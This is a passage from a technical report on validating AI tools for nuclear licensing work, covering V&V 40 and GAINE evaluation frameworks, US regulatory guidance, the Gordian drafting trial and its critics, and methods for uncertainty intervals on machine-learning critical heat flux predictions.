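Searching is the easiest task to defend because the engineer reads the source anyway. The tool may find an obsolete revision, so the engineer has to check the document's status as well as the number. Negative answers are harder to check. If an engineer asks whether any maintenance report mentions a sticking valve and the tool finds none, the engineer has no source to read, and the tool may have missed a report that describes the valve as "slow to close". A negative answer can save time in a first search,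 but it isn't evidence that the valve has never stuck.

Some statements in a system description matter much more than others. A wrong sentence about a building's layout may only confuse readers, but the false leak limit in the Idaho draft could have become a test criterion. It makes sense to let the tool write the prose and have an engineer check each number against the source document. Omissions need a separate check against a list of what the description must contain.

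For an input deck, the independent check has to cover at least the entries that most affect the figure of merit. Alternatively, to depend less on the agent, an engineer can build the deck as usual, have the agent build a second one from the same documents, and investigate every difference. The safety analysis never uses the agent's deck, so the agent's mistakes only waste time. This saves no labour, but it may find human errors. It will miss an error that both decks took from a faulty document.

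Someone who asks a chatbot for the critical heat flux at a given pressure and flow gets a number with no source and no known error. That number is used directly to judge whether the fuel stays cool, and few reviewers could tell from experience if it were 20% too high. A chatbot could reasonably help find a published correlation for the engineer to apply. A machine-learning model trained on measurements is a better choice for predicting the value because engineers can include its measured errors in the safety margin, provided the plant's conditions resemble the test data.

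### ASME V&V 40 and GAINE

No regulator prescribes this procedure. Its first two questions come from *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote as a standard for computer models of medical devices. The user states the question that a decision has to answer and the model's exact role in answering it (the context of use). The user then grades model influence (the weight of the model relative to other evidence) and decision consequence (the harm from a wrong decision). Together they give the model risk, which determines how rigorous the verification, validation and uncertainty analysis must be.

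A recent case shows how the grade depends on the use. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* covers two contexts of use for simulations of an implant that holds broken ribs together. The consequence of a wrong decision was medium in both, but model influence was high in the first and medium in the second, so the first had a higher model risk. The team did its credibility work for both uses at the stricter level, but set the acceptance criterion for each comparison according to its own risk. A reactor designer could do the same with a critical heat flux model used both to screen early designs and to support a licence application.

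The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the two factors to AI in draft guidance in January 2025. BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes the FDA's example of a model used to decide whether patients go home or stay in hospital for monitoring. Influence is high because the decision is based only on the model's output, and consequence is high because a patient sent home by mistake could have a life-threatening reaction without proper treatment.

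V&V 40 has no separate grade for detection. Instead, other evidence lowers the model's influence, which often works well for a physics model but less well for plant data. For example, if an agent's pipe diameter agrees with two old reports, the agent's output appears to have little influence, but the figure in one report may have been copied from the other. To answer the third question, the engineer has to consider whether the supporting evidence is independent.

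Idaho National Laboratory has published a framework for evaluating language models in nuclear power, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*. Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) adapted it from their guideline for evaluating control rooms. GAINE divides a tool's life into four phases: data, development, deployment and monitoring. In each phase, the developer can ask whether the tool is built right (verification), whether it works as intended (validation) and how it compares with alternatives (benchmarking). Each question has an automated test and a human one in every phase, which gives 24 kinds of evaluation.

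Boring and colleagues apply the grid to MIRACLE, a small language model adapted to search and summarise the NRC's public document library. The data-phase evaluations checked whether documents were correctly categorised, for instance that corrective-action reports were not mixed with design documents. Later evaluations tested the model on general and nuclear questions and compared versions in realistic use. A version could do well on automated measures and still have shortcomings in practice, so a good benchmark score is not enough to justify using even a search tool.

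GAINE helps a developer choose tests, but it does not rank uses by risk or set pass marks. It allows a graded approach, so a small tool with no safety role needs only a few of the 24 tests. Boring and colleagues consider human evaluation indispensable when no objective measure of correctness exists, when a plausible answer could mask a model's lack of knowledge, and when people will use the output in a safety-critical setting. By that standard, drafting, deck building and predicting critical heat flux all need human evaluation. An engineer could use these three conditions to decide how much evidence a task requires, then use GAINE to see which kinds are missing.

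### Binding rules and guidance in late 2026

The binding rules for a commercial reactor apply whether or not the owner uses AI. The duty to report errors under section 50.46, for example, has no exception for errors that came from a chatbot. The NRC has published only research and advice specifically about AI.

In June 2023, the agency began checking whether its rules could accommodate AI. The resulting report of October 2024 covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with the regulations. The NRC summarises the finding as a framework that is generally sufficient but needs clarification in places. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, gives the details. The Southwest Research Institute, whose recommendations the report contains, identified potential gaps in 71 guides, or at most one in seven. They fall into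 eight categories:

- implied manual actions
- special computations
- preoperational and initial testing programmes that may omit AI
- habitability under autonomous operation
- periodic testing, monitoring, surveillance and reporting
- software for critical applications
- radiation safety support
- miscellaneous matters, namely training and human factors engineering

Special computations and software for critical applications are the closest to safety calculations. The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and testing and documenting computations and predictions. An NRC working group then compared nine ways to respond. It preferred various forms of guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. Its least favoured options included new rules, making no changes, and relying on industry standards, which do not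 readily cover the gaps. Dennis observes that until guidance exists, applicants and reviewers will struggle to judge whether a submission is complete. He recommends early meetings and sharing draft reports, which is sensible for anyone planning to submit a calculation that relies on AI.

In September 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published a principles paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which is not binding either. The NRC is now working with French and German organisations on a more practical framework. That framework covers how regulators can use language processing in their own oversight, so it will offer little to an applicant with an AI-written input deck.

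Since then, the NRC has mostly added plans rather than requirements. The programme in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* shows that staff discussed a draft report on an AI tabletop exercise in March 2026. A September 2025 session on the same project covered machine learning for monitoring equipment condition. At the workshop of 15 September 2026, the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said the NRC needs to understand what an applicant's AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that a new strategy should follow within months. Applicants would do well to prepare answers to Carusone's three points now.

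A search for these documents should include both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence". According to NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the agency replaced the first term with the second in its communications because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. The new term covers the same technologies and does not indicate a more capable kind of system.

The Department of Energy, which authorises its own nuclear facilities, has binding instructions on generative AI. Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), approved on 29 December, makes staff responsible for the accuracy of any AI output they use and requires them to check it in proportion to the risk and the intended use. Contractors remain under existing rules, which presumably apply to the engineers at Idaho National Laboratory because a contractor operates it.

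The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is stricter about its own work. DNFSB's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes the Board as a federal agency that provides independent safety oversight of the Energy Department. DNFSB's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), directive D-431.1, bars staff from putting AI output into decisions or work products until qualified staff have independently evaluated it. AI may never be the sole or primary basis for agency action. Anyone who uses a citation supplied by an AI tool must open the cited source. The effort spent on checking must match the importance of the use, but the directive gives no scale for this. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB enters brave new world of generative AI for safety* (2026) dates the policy to 29 December 2025, while the signed copy has an approval date of 29 January 2026. The directive binds the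 Board's staff and contractors, but not the facilities the Board oversees or commercial reactor owners.

### The Gordian trial of March 2026

The Energy Department's best-known trial so far involved a task like the second of the four above, but larger. In March 2026, the department announced that Gordian, an AI tool made by Everstar, had produced a 208-page licensing document in about a day. The department estimated that a team would typically need four to six weeks. Idaho and Argonne National Laboratories and Microsoft also took part. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* lists the NRC as a collaborator too and describes the result as a licence application. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), which is more detailed, does not list the NRC and describes the document as chapter 5 of an application.

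The subject was a generic high-temperature gas reactor at Idaho, as in the earlier trial with gpt-4o. Gordian received three safety analyses written by experts: one for the whole Idaho site, a preliminary one for the reactor, and one for the DOME test facility. It could also retrieve federal regulations and documents from the NRC's library. Experts had written "skill modules", instructions that specified what each section needed and required the tool to cite its sources and check its own work.

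One subject-matter expert reviewed the result and, according to a department spokesperson, found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that still needs work. The spokesperson said that Gordian could identify missing or inconsistent information in the source documents but had more trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. In an invented example, a system normally runs at 6 to 7 megapascals and must never exceed 8. If a draft gave that limit as the top of the normal range, operators who followed it could run the system with no safety margin.

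The published accounts do not report how many wrong numbers or omissions the draft contained, how long the review took, how long the experts spent on the skill modules, or how much more work the draft would need before it could be submitted. The four to six weeks is an estimate of how long such a chapter usually takes, since no team wrote the same chapter by hand for comparison. The trial shows that Gordian can produce a long draft quickly, which few people would have doubted by March 2026, but not how much time an applicant would save.

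### The dispute over AI-drafted licensing documents

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, argue that licensing exists so that the people responsible for a plant understand its risks and can control them, and that the documents are only a means to that end. People gain this understanding by identifying hazards, comparing designs and working out why the plant is safe. A company that has a language model write the documents could end up with a convincing safety case that nobody there fully understands. Guerra and Khlaaf also expect reviewers to trust the text too readily, and think that a review careful enough to prevent this would probably take longer than writing without AI.

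In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute, which published Guerra and Khlaaf's report, argues that the federal government should ban generative AI from nuclear permitting because even tiny errors could have catastrophic consequences.

Supporters reply that experts remain in charge. The Energy Department wants AI to write drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily in October 2026 that AI gets the work "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but the expert must examine the result and is responsible for it. Bill Gates, the founder of TerraPower, said his company uses AI to check designs and help with paperwork such as NRC permits. He called it a fantastic tool if people use it carefully.

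Guerra and Khlaaf are right about the purpose of licensing, but how far their objection applies depends on the material the tool is given. Gordian rearranged safety analyses that experts had already written, so they had already done much of the thinking. A tool that writes the first safety analysis from design documents, as in the gpt-4o trial, could replace more of that thinking. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, who leads a University of Wyoming project that uses AI to run nuclear fuel simulations, supports AI tools but partly shares the concern. She told Cowboy State Daily that she would not want students to use such tools while they are still learning the calculations.

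Neither side cites evidence that measures whether engineers understand a plant less well after reviewing an AI draft than after writing their own. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2025 NASA review of language models in safety arguments, which found no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise it. To test for a difference in understanding, researchers could have one group of engineers write a chapter and another review an AI draft, then question both groups about the plant.

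Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence on accuracy is dated. They cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and they also cite reports that newer models hallucinate more. In the Idaho comparison, though, only the older gpt-4o tool got the leak limit wrong. Guerra and Khlaaf also contrast the test scores with the 95% to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems, but the share of quiz questions a model gets right is not comparable to the chance that a safety system works. Their underlying point still applies to better models, because even a low error rate leaves some wrong numbers in a long chapter.

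The evidence that review takes longer than writing is also weak. Guerra and Khlaaf rely on a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, but it tested early-2025 tools on software. A rough calculation for the Gordian chapter suggests that review could be faster. If each of the 208 pages contains five numbers and tracing one to its source takes four minutes, the job takes about 69 hours, or nine working days for one person. Even with another week to look for omissions and faulty reasoning, this is less than the department's estimate of four to six weeks for a team. Because that estimate is uncertain and the inputs are guesses, the calculation shows only that a saving is plausible.

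The supporters' case has a different weakness, which is that an expert who is responsible for a draft may still miss its errors. The specialists in the gpt-4o trial found gross mistakes, but nobody knows how many subtler ones they missed, because nobody had a full list of the errors. One person judged Gordian's draft and described its general standard, so the draft could still contain dozens of wrong values.

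The published evidence therefore justifies neither a complete ban on AI, which would also rule out document searches that an engineer can check in a minute, nor reliance on AI-drafted chapters. The Energy Department already envisages using the same approach for more chapters, quality-assurance documents and fuel-plant licensing. Its planned pilot could supply some of the missing evidence. The pilot would use approved safety analyses from willing participants, so reviewers could trace every number in a draft to an approved source, count the errors and record how long the work takes.

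## Putting an uncertainty interval on a machine-learning prediction

A machine-learning model of critical heat flux returns a single number, such as 2.0 megawatts per square metre (MW/m²). To use it in a safety calculation, engineers need to know how far below that number the true critical heat flux could lie, because the fuel starts to overheat once the heat flux in the core exceeds the true value. Six common methods produce an interval around the prediction. They differ in how much computation they need and which errors they account for, and each can give an interval that is too narrow.

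### The benchmark data

The international benchmark on critical heat flux gives every participant the same data, a public NRC database of 24,579 measurements collected over 60 years from 59 sources (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*). In each experiment, water flowed through a vertical tube heated evenly along its length until cooling at the wall broke down. Experimenters detected the breakdown by eye, by thermocouple, by a change in electrical resistance or by the tube burning out.

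The experimenters measured the pressure, the mass flux (the mass of water passing through each square metre per second), the inlet temperature and the critical heat flux, and recorded the tube's diameter and heated length. The database also includes two calculated quantities. Outlet quality is roughly the fraction of the flow that has turned to steam by the end of the tube, and inlet subcooling is the heat that the entering water still needs to reach boiling point. The tubes are 2 to 16 mm wide, and the pressures range from 0.1 to 20 megapascals. The largest source contributes 5,252 points and the smallest contributes one.

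The calculated quantities can ruin a model. The outlet quality comes from a heat balance:

outlet enthalpy = inlet enthalpy + 4qL / (GD),

where q is the heat flux, L the heated length, G the mass flux and D the diameter. In the database, q is the critical heat flux. A model that receives the outlet quality along with the pressure, inlet temperature, L, G and D can therefore solve the equation for q. It would score almost perfectly in tests without having learned anything about boiling, and an interval based on its test errors would be absurdly narrow. In a plant calculation, where the outlet quality follows from the actual power, the model would return the actual heat flux as the critical one. Le Corre and colleagues therefore tell participants who use the outlet quality to leave out at least one of the other quantities.

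Some of the data are also poor. Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, removed 1,707 points before training their models. These came from tests in which the water entered at boiling point, which can make the flow unstable, and from three sources that they considered unreliable, partly because values had been read off scatter plots.

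Participants compare their models with the 2006 Groeneveld lookup table, which the nuclear industry uses widely. It lists the critical heat flux in an 8 mm tube for many combinations of pressure, mass flux and quality. The analyst interpolates between entries and multiplies the result by (D / 8 mm)^−0.5, which lowers it by 29% for a 16 mm tube. On the benchmark data, the table's average error is 19.8%, and its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, is 36.3%. The benchmark specification appears to swap the labels of these two figures. The organisers' example neural network has an average error of 8.0% and a root-mean-square error of 12.6%.

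The results of the benchmark's first phase are still preliminary. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise*, count 48 models from 31 institutions, slightly more than in earlier reports. Thirty were neural networks, 17 used decision trees, and one was a Gaussian process. On the public data, the better models had errors three to five times smaller than the lookup table's. The organisers also had 560 measurements that participants had not seen. For those within the range of the public data, errors were up to two to three times smaller than the table's. The tree-based models generally did best.

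The first phase did not require uncertainty estimates, but its results showed why they are needed. The organisers had every model predict critical heat flux while one input varied and the others stayed fixed. The predictions differed widely where there were no measurements nearby, even inside the overall range of the data. A user with only one of these models would have seen a smooth curve and no sign of a problem. The second phase was to include a task on uncertainty and move on to more complex geometries. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (2025) collects measurements for this phase from tubes with uneven heating.

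### Measurement scatter and model error

An interval has to account for two kinds of error. Measurements scatter, so two experiments under the same recorded conditions give different results. The model is also imperfect, because it learned from limited data and its training involved chance. Cazzola and colleagues add the two variances:

total variance = noise variance + model variance.

The square root of the total variance is the standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the prediction plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations is a 95% interval. More data of the same quality reduce the model variance but not the noise variance. The model variance corresponds roughly to epistemic uncertainty and the noise variance to aleatory uncertainty, although some of the scatter comes from old instruments rather than real variation in a reactor.

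The size of the error also depends on the conditions, partly because boiling can fail in two ways. In departure from nucleate boiling, a blanket of steam separates the wall from the water. In dryout, steam fills most of the tube, and the thin film of water left on the wall disappears. Cazzola and colleagues use the Breusch-Pagan test to check whether the size of a model's errors varies with the conditions. The analyst fits a linear regression that predicts the squared errors from the model's inputs, then multiplies its R² (the share of the variation it explains) by the number of data points. With five inputs, a result above about 11 is evidence at the 5% level that the size of the errors varies. If it does, an interval of constant width would be too narrow under some conditions and too wide under others.

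### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts critical heat flux from measurements taken under similar conditions. The analyst chooses a kernel, a function that states how strongly the critical heat fluxes at two sets of conditions are correlated. The correlation falls as the conditions move apart, at a rate that the software fits to the data. For new conditions, the prediction and its variance are

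mean = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

variance = c − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k + s².

Here y is the list of measured values minus their average. K holds the kernel values for all pairs of training points, and k holds those between the training points and the new conditions. I is the identity matrix, c is the variance before any measurements, and s² is the noise variance. The last s² accounts for the scatter in the measurements, and the rest of the variance formula accounts for the lack of nearby data.

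Suppose the standard deviation is 1 MW/m² before any measurements, and there is one noise-free measurement. At conditions with a correlation of 0.9 to that measurement, the variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which gives a standard deviation of 0.44 MW/m². At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.87 MW/m², so the measurement hardly helps.

Gaussian processes work well with small datasets but require too much computation for many large ones. For the full benchmark database, the covariance matrix K has 604 million entries, and doubling the number of points multiplies the computing time by about eight. Approximate versions need less computation but add their own error.

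The measured values y affect the interval only through the fitted kernel and noise, because they do not appear in the variance formula. A sudden change in critical heat flux between two measurements therefore does not widen the interval there. In one series of the benchmark data, for example, the critical heat flux drops sharply at an outlet quality of about 0.4. The interval is also too narrow wherever the scatter is larger than average, because the standard version uses the same s² everywhere.

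### Bayesian neural networks

Training an ordinary neural network produces one fixed value for each of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, p(w), and updates it with the data:

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) × p(w).

Weights that explain the measurements well become more probable. The exact calculation is too large for a neural network, so the software usually fits a simpler distribution, such as an independent normal distribution for each weight. To make a prediction, it draws many sets of weights and runs the network once with each. If every run returns a mean and a noise variance, then

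total variance = average of the noise variances + variance of the means.

The method therefore accounts for both kinds of error. However, its network has about twice as many parameters, takes longer to train and has to be run many times for each prediction.

Intervals tend to be too narrow when the simpler distribution approximates the exact one poorly. Very different combinations of weights can fit the same data equally well, but a set of independent normal distributions usually covers only a small region around one of them, so the model variance leaves out other plausible predictions.

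### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's neurons at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Analysts normally switch all the neurons back on before making predictions. In Monte Carlo dropout, they keep switching neurons off at random and repeat each prediction, perhaps 100 times. The average is the prediction, and

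total variance = variance of the repeated predictions + s².

The repeated predictions cover only model error, so the analyst must estimate the noise variance s² separately or train the network to output it. The method takes little compute because it needs only one trained network.

The main weakness of Monte Carlo dropout is that the spread of its predictions depends on the dropout rate, which analysts often choose for accuracy. The benchmark's example network uses a rate of 1% in its first two layers. At that rate, repeated predictions would probably be almost identical, even where the network is badly wrong. A higher rate would widen the interval, but there is no general reason to expect the interval to widen by the right amount.

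### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a mean μ and a noise variance σ². Training minimises

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²),

averaged over the measurements y. The first term penalises a large stated variance, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with it. The total variance is the mean predicted variance plus the variance of the means, as for a Bayesian neural network.

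Suppose five networks predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 MW/m², and each estimates a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The mean predicted variance is 0.01 and the variance of the means is 0.004, for a total variance of 0.014 and a standard deviation of 0.118. The 95% interval is 1.77 to 2.23. An analyst who used only the variance of the means would get 1.88 to 2.12, about half as wide.

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as long to train as one, unless the networks train in parallel. Leaving out the noise variance makes the intervals too narrow, as in the example. They can also be too narrow because all the networks learn from the same data and usually have the same structure. If the networks all make the same error, the variance of their means is small even though the predictions are wrong.

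Networks that overfit their training data also underestimate the noise. Cazzola and colleagues compensate for this in a single network by multiplying the first term of the formula by a weight γ and the second by 1 − γ. The best-fitting σ² is then (1 − γ)/γ times what it would otherwise be, so a γ of 0.4 increases the standard deviation by 22%. The analyst still has to check against other data whether 22% is enough.

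### Quantile regression

The methods so far usually assume a normal distribution to turn a standard deviation into an interval. Quantile regression predicts the ends of the interval directly. To train a lower bound b that 2.5% of measurements should fall below, the analyst minimises the pinball loss:

- 0.025 × (y − b) if the measurement y is above the bound
- 0.975 × (b − y) if it is below the bound

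Training a model to predict a lower bound on critical heat flux penalizes a measurement 0.1 MW/m² below the bound 39 times as much as one 0.1 MW/m² above it. The total penalty is lowest when about 2.5% of the measurements lie below the bound. Reversing the weights gives the upper bound. The interval does not have to be symmetrical, and it can widen where the measurements scatter more. Since only a low critical heat flux endangers the fuel, an analyst could train just a lower bound, for example one with 5% of the measurements below it.

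Quantile regression takes about as much computation as training one or two ordinary models. However, it covers only the scatter in the data, not the chance that the bounds are wrong because there were few measurements nearby. Bounds far out in the tail also depend on very little data, since only 25 of 1,000 measurements should fall below a 2.5% bound. A flexible model can fit its lower bound closely to those 25 points and still have many more than 2.5% of new measurements fall below it.

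Cazzola and colleagues use a related method in which a network outputs a prediction and both bounds of its interval. The training formula favors narrow intervals but penalizes them if fewer measurements than intended fall inside. This controls coverage on the training data but does not guarantee it for new measurements.

### Split conformal prediction by hand

Conformal prediction can give a guarantee for new measurements. It works with any finished model, including a lookup table, and needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. For example, an analyst might want a 95% interval and have held back 99 measurements not used to train or tune the model.

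1. Predict the critical heat flux for each of the 99 measurements.
2. Calculate each relative error as |measured − predicted| / predicted.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 0.95 by 99 + 1, which gives 95, and take the 95th smallest error. If the result is not a whole number, round it up. Suppose the 95th error is 12%.
5. Apply this percentage to the new prediction. For 2.0 MW/m², 12% is 0.24, so the interval is 1.76 to 2.24.

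If the fuel operates at 1.5 MW/m², the predicted critical heat flux is 2.0 / 1.5 = 1.33 times the operating value. At the lower end of the interval, the ratio is 1.76 / 1.5 = 1.17, so the margin above 1 is about half as large.

The errors in step 2 are relative to the prediction because the analyst will have that number in the plant calculation. The benchmark's percentage errors are relative to the measured value. If the 12% were also relative to the measured value, the interval would be 2.0 / 1.12 to 2.0 / 0.88, or 1.79 to 2.27, not 1.76 to 2.24.

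The analyst could instead calculate only a lower bound. Step 2 would then use (predicted − measured) / predicted and keep the sign, so only predictions that are too high count as large errors. If the 95th smallest value were 9%, the lower bound would be 1.82 MW/m² and the ratio 1.21. The analyst should choose between the two versions before seeing which gives the better result.

The computation takes seconds. The main drawback is that the model can't learn from the held-back measurements. A 95% interval needs at least 19 of them, because with fewer the rank in step 4 exceeds the number of errors available.

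### What the conformal guarantee leaves open

The method relies on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the measurements carries no information. The new case must be like another draw from the same source as the 99 held-back ones. Its error is then equally likely to fall in any position among theirs. The 99 sorted errors leave 100 possible positions, 95 of which are at or below the 95th error, so the interval has at least a 95% probability of containing the true value.

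A reactor calculation can easily violate this assumption. The benchmark measurements come from single tubes, while reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods with spacers between them. Even tube measurements from a different laboratory may not be exchangeable with the benchmark data. If the model's errors are larger in the new setting, 12% is too small.

When the assumption does hold, the guarantee applies only to the average over all conditions, so coverage may be too low in the conditions that matter most. Suppose that 90% of cases are mild and 10% are severe, and that the interval covers 99% of the mild cases but only 59% of the severe ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, as intended, but the interval misses the true value in about two of every five severe cases.

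The interval's actual coverage also depends on which measurements the analyst happened to hold back. Cazzola and colleagues give its distribution, which is Beta(95, 5) for 99 measurements and the 95th error. The average coverage is 95%, but in about one case in twenty it is below 91%. The chance that it is at least 95% is only about 56%, far below the 95% that a 95/95 statement requires. With 999 held-back measurements, the actual coverage falls below about 94% in one case in twenty.

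The interval is for the next measured value, so it cannot correct an error that all the measurements share, such as the error from instruments that read 5% too high.

### Conformal intervals that vary in width

The simplest conformal method uses absolute errors and gives every prediction an interval of the same width. This would be a poor choice for critical heat flux, which ranges from 0.05 to 16.3 MW/m² in the benchmark data. An interval of plus or minus 0.24 MW/m² would be far too wide at the bottom of that range and probably too narrow at the top. The example uses relative errors, which work better because the interval widens as the prediction increases.

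Logarithms have a similar effect. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026) uses them for the swelling of reactor materials under irradiation, which also varies over a wide range. If the 95th smallest error in the natural logarithm were 0.12, the interval around a prediction of 2.0 MW/m² would be 1.77 to 2.25.

A more general approach is scaled conformal prediction. The analyst divides each held-back error by an estimate σ(x) of how large the error should be under those conditions, finds the 95th smallest ratio q, and uses

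prediction ± q × σ(x).

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) recommends scaling in fusion research for the same reason. The estimate σ(x) can come from a deep ensemble or any of the other methods. If the ensemble's standard deviations are all half as large as they should be, q doubles and corrects the intervals. But q can't correct a σ(x) that is too small only in severe conditions. Cazzola and colleagues train a second network to predict the size of the first network's errors on its own training data. These errors are usually smaller than errors on new data, but q compensates if they are smaller by about the same factor everywhere.

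### Models that correct a physical correlation

All these methods put an interval around whatever the model predicts. A better starting prediction can make the interval narrower, and physics can help to supply one. A hybrid model first calculates the critical heat flux with an established correlation, a formula fitted to experiments. A machine-learning model then predicts the difference between the formula and the measurement:

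final prediction = correlation + predicted correction.

If the correlation gives 1.9 MW/m² and the predicted correction is 0.1, the final prediction is 2.0.

*Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared hybrid models with purely data-driven ones. The team used two correlations, Biasi and Bowring, and three uncertainty methods: an ensemble of 20 networks, a Bayesian neural network with 200 draws per prediction, and a deep Gaussian process, which stacks Gaussian processes in layers. They kept only dryout measurements within the valid range of both correlations. They trained each model once on 7,350 points and once on only nine, and tested every version on the same 920 or so other points. The table shows the average error in percent. The correlations alone had average errors of 6.9% (Biasi)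 and 6.8% (Bowring).

| Training points and method | Data only | Biasi hybrid | Bowring hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,350, ensemble | 1.95 | 1.85 | 1.88 |
| 7,350, Bayesian neural network | 2.82 | 2.80 | 2.91 |
| 7,350, deep Gaussian process | 6.35 | 4.20 | 5.17 |
| 9, ensemble | 35.4 | 6.08 | 6.35 |
| 9, Bayesian neural network | 89.6 | 9.57 | 6.47 |
| 9, deep Gaussian process | 62.9 | 11.1 | 10.3 |

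With plenty of data, the correlation made little difference to the neural networks. The Bowring hybrid was slightly worse than the data-only model when both were Bayesian neural networks, although Furlong and colleagues write that the hybrids did better in all cases. With nine data points, the data-only models were useless, unlike the hybrids, but three of the six hybrids still did worse than the correlation they were meant to improve. The nine-point test was also easier than a real shortage of data, because the team had chosen the networks' settings using many more measurements.

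If errors are normally distributed, the average error should be about 0.8 times the average predicted standard deviation. For the Biasi ensemble trained on 7,350 points, the predicted standard deviation averaged 1.3%, which implies an average error of about 1.0%, but the actual average was 1.85%. With nine training points, the predicted standard deviation averaged 1.9% and the error averaged 6.1%. The ensemble's intervals were therefore much too narrow, at least on average, probably because the team used only the disagreement between the 20 networks and left out the noise variance. For the Biasi version of the Bayesian neural network, whose output includes a noise term, the predicted standard deviation averaged 3.9% with 7,350 points. This implies an average error of 3.1%, slightly more than the actual 2.8%.

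Furlong and colleagues found the Bayesian neural network better calibrated, but they prefer the Biasi ensemble for future use in a production code because it is the most accurate model and they consider it well calibrated. For a safety margin, the Bayesian neural network's intervals look like the better choice unless someone adds the missing noise term to the ensemble or rescales its intervals with held-out data. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) then puts both kinds of model into CTF, a thermal-hydraulics code.

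The low errors in this study do not show that hybrids are several times better than the benchmark's example network, which had an average error of 8.0%. Furlong and colleagues worked with a narrower range of conditions and gave their models the inlet subcooling instead of the outlet quality. The choice of data greatly affects the measured error. On the full benchmark data, for example, Cazzola and colleagues put the root-mean-square error of the Biasi correlation at 66%. Furlong and colleagues also split their data at random, so training and test points often came from the same experiments, and errors on a new experiment would probably be larger.

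### Comparisons of the interval methods

Wu and colleagues compared most of the methods on an artificial problem with a known correct interval. They generated 1,000 points along a curve, with scatter that was ten times larger in the middle than at the ends, and used each method to produce a 95% interval. Split conformal prediction, Monte Carlo dropout and a Gaussian process with constant noise all produced bands of almost constant width, which were too narrow in the middle. The Bayesian neural network adapted slightly. The deep ensemble and a scaled conformal method came closest to the correct interval. The scaled method worked well when a tree-based model estimated the size of the errors and less well when a neural network did.

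Wu and colleagues then predicted neutron flux in SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor, from measurements with a statistical error of about 7%. The deep ensemble gave the narrowest intervals, Monte Carlo dropout gave the widest, and the Bayesian neural network was in between. The correct intervals are unknown, so the narrowest may be the most precise or the most overconfident. They judged both comparisons mainly from plots and did not report what share of new measurements fell within each method's intervals, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

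For critical heat flux, Cazzola and colleagues found that conformal prediction gave reliable overall calibration. Networks that learned their uncertainty during training produced intervals that better followed the changes between boiling regimes. Scaled conformal prediction can combine the two approaches.

### Choosing a method

None of these studies compares all six methods on critical heat flux data, so any recommendation is partly a judgment. With thousands of measurements, a reasonable choice is a deep ensemble that includes the noise variance, followed by scaled conformal prediction on held-back data. With a few dozen, a Gaussian process that corrects a published correlation is more promising, though the poor nine-point results for deep Gaussian processes are a reason to compare it with the correlation alone. If an existing model can't be retrained, conformal prediction is the obvious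 option. The data sizes in the table are rules of thumb.

| Method | Data size | Computing cost | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Dozens to a few thousand points | Low for small datasets, rises steeply with size | None |
| Bayesian neural network | Thousands | High in training, many runs per prediction | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Thousands | One network, many runs per prediction | None |
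| Deep ensemble | Thousands | One training run for each network, often 5 to 20 | None |
| Quantile regression | Thousands, with enough in the tails | One or two training runs | None |
| Split conformal prediction | At least 19 held-back points for 95%, preferably about 1,000 | Negligible once the model exists | On average, if the new case is exchangeable with the held-back data |
| Deep ensemble with scaled conformal prediction | Thousands, plus the held-back points | Same as the ensemble | Same as split conformal prediction, with widths that vary by condition |

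## Testing whether the intervals hold

To test whether 95% intervals hold, an engineer sets aside whole experiments as test data, measures the intervals' coverage and width, plots their calibration, and repeats the measurements for each physical region. The choice of test data comes first because a poor choice makes later results meaningless.

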